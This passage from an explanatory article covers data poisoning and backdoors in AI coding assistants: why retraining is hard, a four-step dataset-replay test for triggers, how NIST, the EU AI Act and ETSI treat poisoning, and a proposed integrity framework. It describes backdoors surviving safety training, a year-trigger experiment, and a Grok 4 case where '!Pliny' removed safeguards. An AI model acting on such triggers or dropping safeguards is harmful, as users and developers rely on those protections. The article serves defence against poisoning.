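The second group is easy to overlook because the training data may look normal. Banerjee warns that a poisoned agent could pass a backdoor on to later models through the data it generates. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend recording which model generated each synthetic example.

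Developers can trace the assistant's code only if they labelled it when they accepted it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional scenario set in 2028 in which the developer of a widely used coding agent discovers a backdoor after nine months. By then, nobody can distinguish the safe code from the poisoned code, and users have to rewrite years of software. The accounting company would have a smaller version of this problem. It could start by reviewing the assistant's code that handles logins, payments and customer data, and warn any customers who had received code from the assistant.

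### Why retraining is harder than restoring a file

If an intruder changes a file, the company can replace it with a clean copy. But if a model has already trained on the changed file, replacing the file doesn't change the model's weights, and the company can't simply subtract what the bad examples added.

Subtracting a poisoned example's update may not undo its effect once training has continued. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and each training example moves it halfway towards that example's target value. A poisoned example with a target of 10 moves the weight to 5, and then a clean example with a target of 2 moves it to 3.5. Subtracting the 5 that the poisoned example added gives −1.5, but training on the clean example alone would have given 1. The subtraction fails because the poisoned example also changed how far the clean one moved the weight. In a real run, this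 happens to billions of weights over thousands of steps.

The surest remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the poisoning and retrain without the bad examples. For the accounting company, repeating the full training run takes 1,280 GPU-hours. If the base model is suspect, the company should discard everything built on it and choose another base.

Training the poisoned model further on clean data is cheaper, but the backdoor may survive. Banerjee cites experiments by Anthropic in which backdoors persisted through standard safety training. A developer can test whether a known trigger still works, but the model may have other triggers the developer doesn't know about.

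Large developers have a strong incentive to try the cheaper remedy anyway. Banerjee and Aarne warn that restarting a frontier model's training could be financially catastrophic. They want government research agencies to fund work on ways to remove or override a backdoor without knowing its trigger.

### Running the dataset through the model

Banerjee proposes using the training data to find the trigger. If poisoned examples taught the model to misbehave when it encounters a certain phrase, that phrase should be somewhere in the examples. The company would

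1. keep a tamper-proof copy of the exact data that the model learned from;
2. give the trained model the question from each example and record its answer;
3. look for answers that show dangerous behaviour;
4. compare the questions that produced them to find what they have in common.

The copy must be tamper-proof, or an attacker could destroy the evidence by deleting the poisoned examples from it. Banerjee warns that this is hard to guarantee, and is unsure whether AI companies would run a test that needs so much computation by default. Reading a pre-training dataset once takes about a third as much arithmetic as training on it once, and generating answers takes more. The accounting company has only 5,000 questions from its vendor, so it could easily run the test.

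The company may also need to know what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Banerjee thinks this is manageable because only a few kinds of backdoor are truly dangerous. Insecure code is a difficult case, though, because ordinary models also write some. Comparing the model's answers with those of the base model would help show which flaws are new.

The test would miss some backdoors. Banerjee describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on the behaviour of the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the evil Terminator from the first film. The training data contained no example of the bad behaviour, so the model had generalised to both the trigger and the response. The test would also miss a backdoor that an attacker added by editing the weights or swapping the whole model, because its trigger need not appear in any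 dataset.

### What official texts require or advise

Three official texts are relevant to these measures. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) is a project to adapt the US government's general catalogue of security controls to AI. The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the part of the EU AI Act on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. ETSI's standard covers any AI system an organisation intends to deploy.

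| Text | Status in December 2026 | Poisoning and training data |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's overlays | In preparation | The January outline names poisoning in its monitoring control; integrity and provenance controls have no AI-specific text yet |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but not yet in application for high-risk systems | Names data poisoning and model poisoning, without prescribing particular measures |
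| ETSI's standard | Published in December 2025 | Names data poisoning and requires records of public training data |

NIST renamed its project on 20 October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". NIST had planned to publish the first two drafts by the quarter ending in June 2026, but the project page still lists nothing newer than the January outline. That outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts machine failures or ranks job applicants. Most of its detailed text applies general security practices, such as least privilege and vulnerability scanning, to AI components. The overlay for generative AI, which would suit a coding assistant, is due later. NIST (2025) describes a related mapping of controls for AI developers as "resources pending".

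Article 15 is the only one of the three that is law. It requires high-risk systems to have measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of data or pre-trained components. Some systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment are high-risk, but the accounting company's coding assistant probably would not be. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because the technical standards were late. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

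Companies that follow a *harmonised standard* are presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act. By October 2026, only one such standard had appeared, on quality management. The cybersecurity standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), was still a draft when it went out for comment in May. Its scope repeats Article 15's wording on poisoning almost exactly, according to the summary in StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*.

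ETSI's standard gives the most specific instructions of the three. Developers must publish hashes of the model components they share, separate their training environments from other systems, and rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use. The standard also recommends analysing logs for signs of poisoning. None of the three specifically requires checking the training data's hash or signature before each run, though the joint guidance of May 2025 recommends it.

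### The argument over a missing integrity framework

Banerjee argues that AI integrity lacks an equivalent of *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting models from theft. RAND's framework matches defences to increasingly capable attackers, so a developer can decide which attackers it needs to keep out and what that would take. Because the framework addresses theft, a developer could follow it fully and still train on poisoned data.

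Banerjee and Aarne have since gone part of the way towards filling this gap. They propose that NIST add integrity to a common standard with three levels, borrowed from RAND's scale:

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal groups, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | 10 people and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies | 100 people for a year and up to $10 million |
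| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for several years and up to $1 billion |

They list subjects that the standard should cover, including data provenance, access controls and insider threats, but leave the detailed requirements for each level to NIST. The three official texts don't set requirements for each level either. ETSI sets one baseline for everybody, NIST organises its overlays by type of AI, and Article 15 requires measures appropriate to the risks.

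Levels based on an attacker's budget may also suit theft better than poisoning. A thief has to get into the developer's systems, which costs more as the defences improve, whereas a poisoner may only need to publish something that the developer will collect. Banerjee gives the example of xAI's Grok 4, whose training data included many X posts by Pliny the Liberator, a security researcher who publishes prompts that bypass models' safety rules. Typing "!Pliny" was then enough to remove the model's safeguards, although Pliny had apparently not intended to create a backdoor. A developer could meet the SL5 requirements for network security and still collect those posts, so an integrity framework would have to consider what attackers can reach as well as their budgets.
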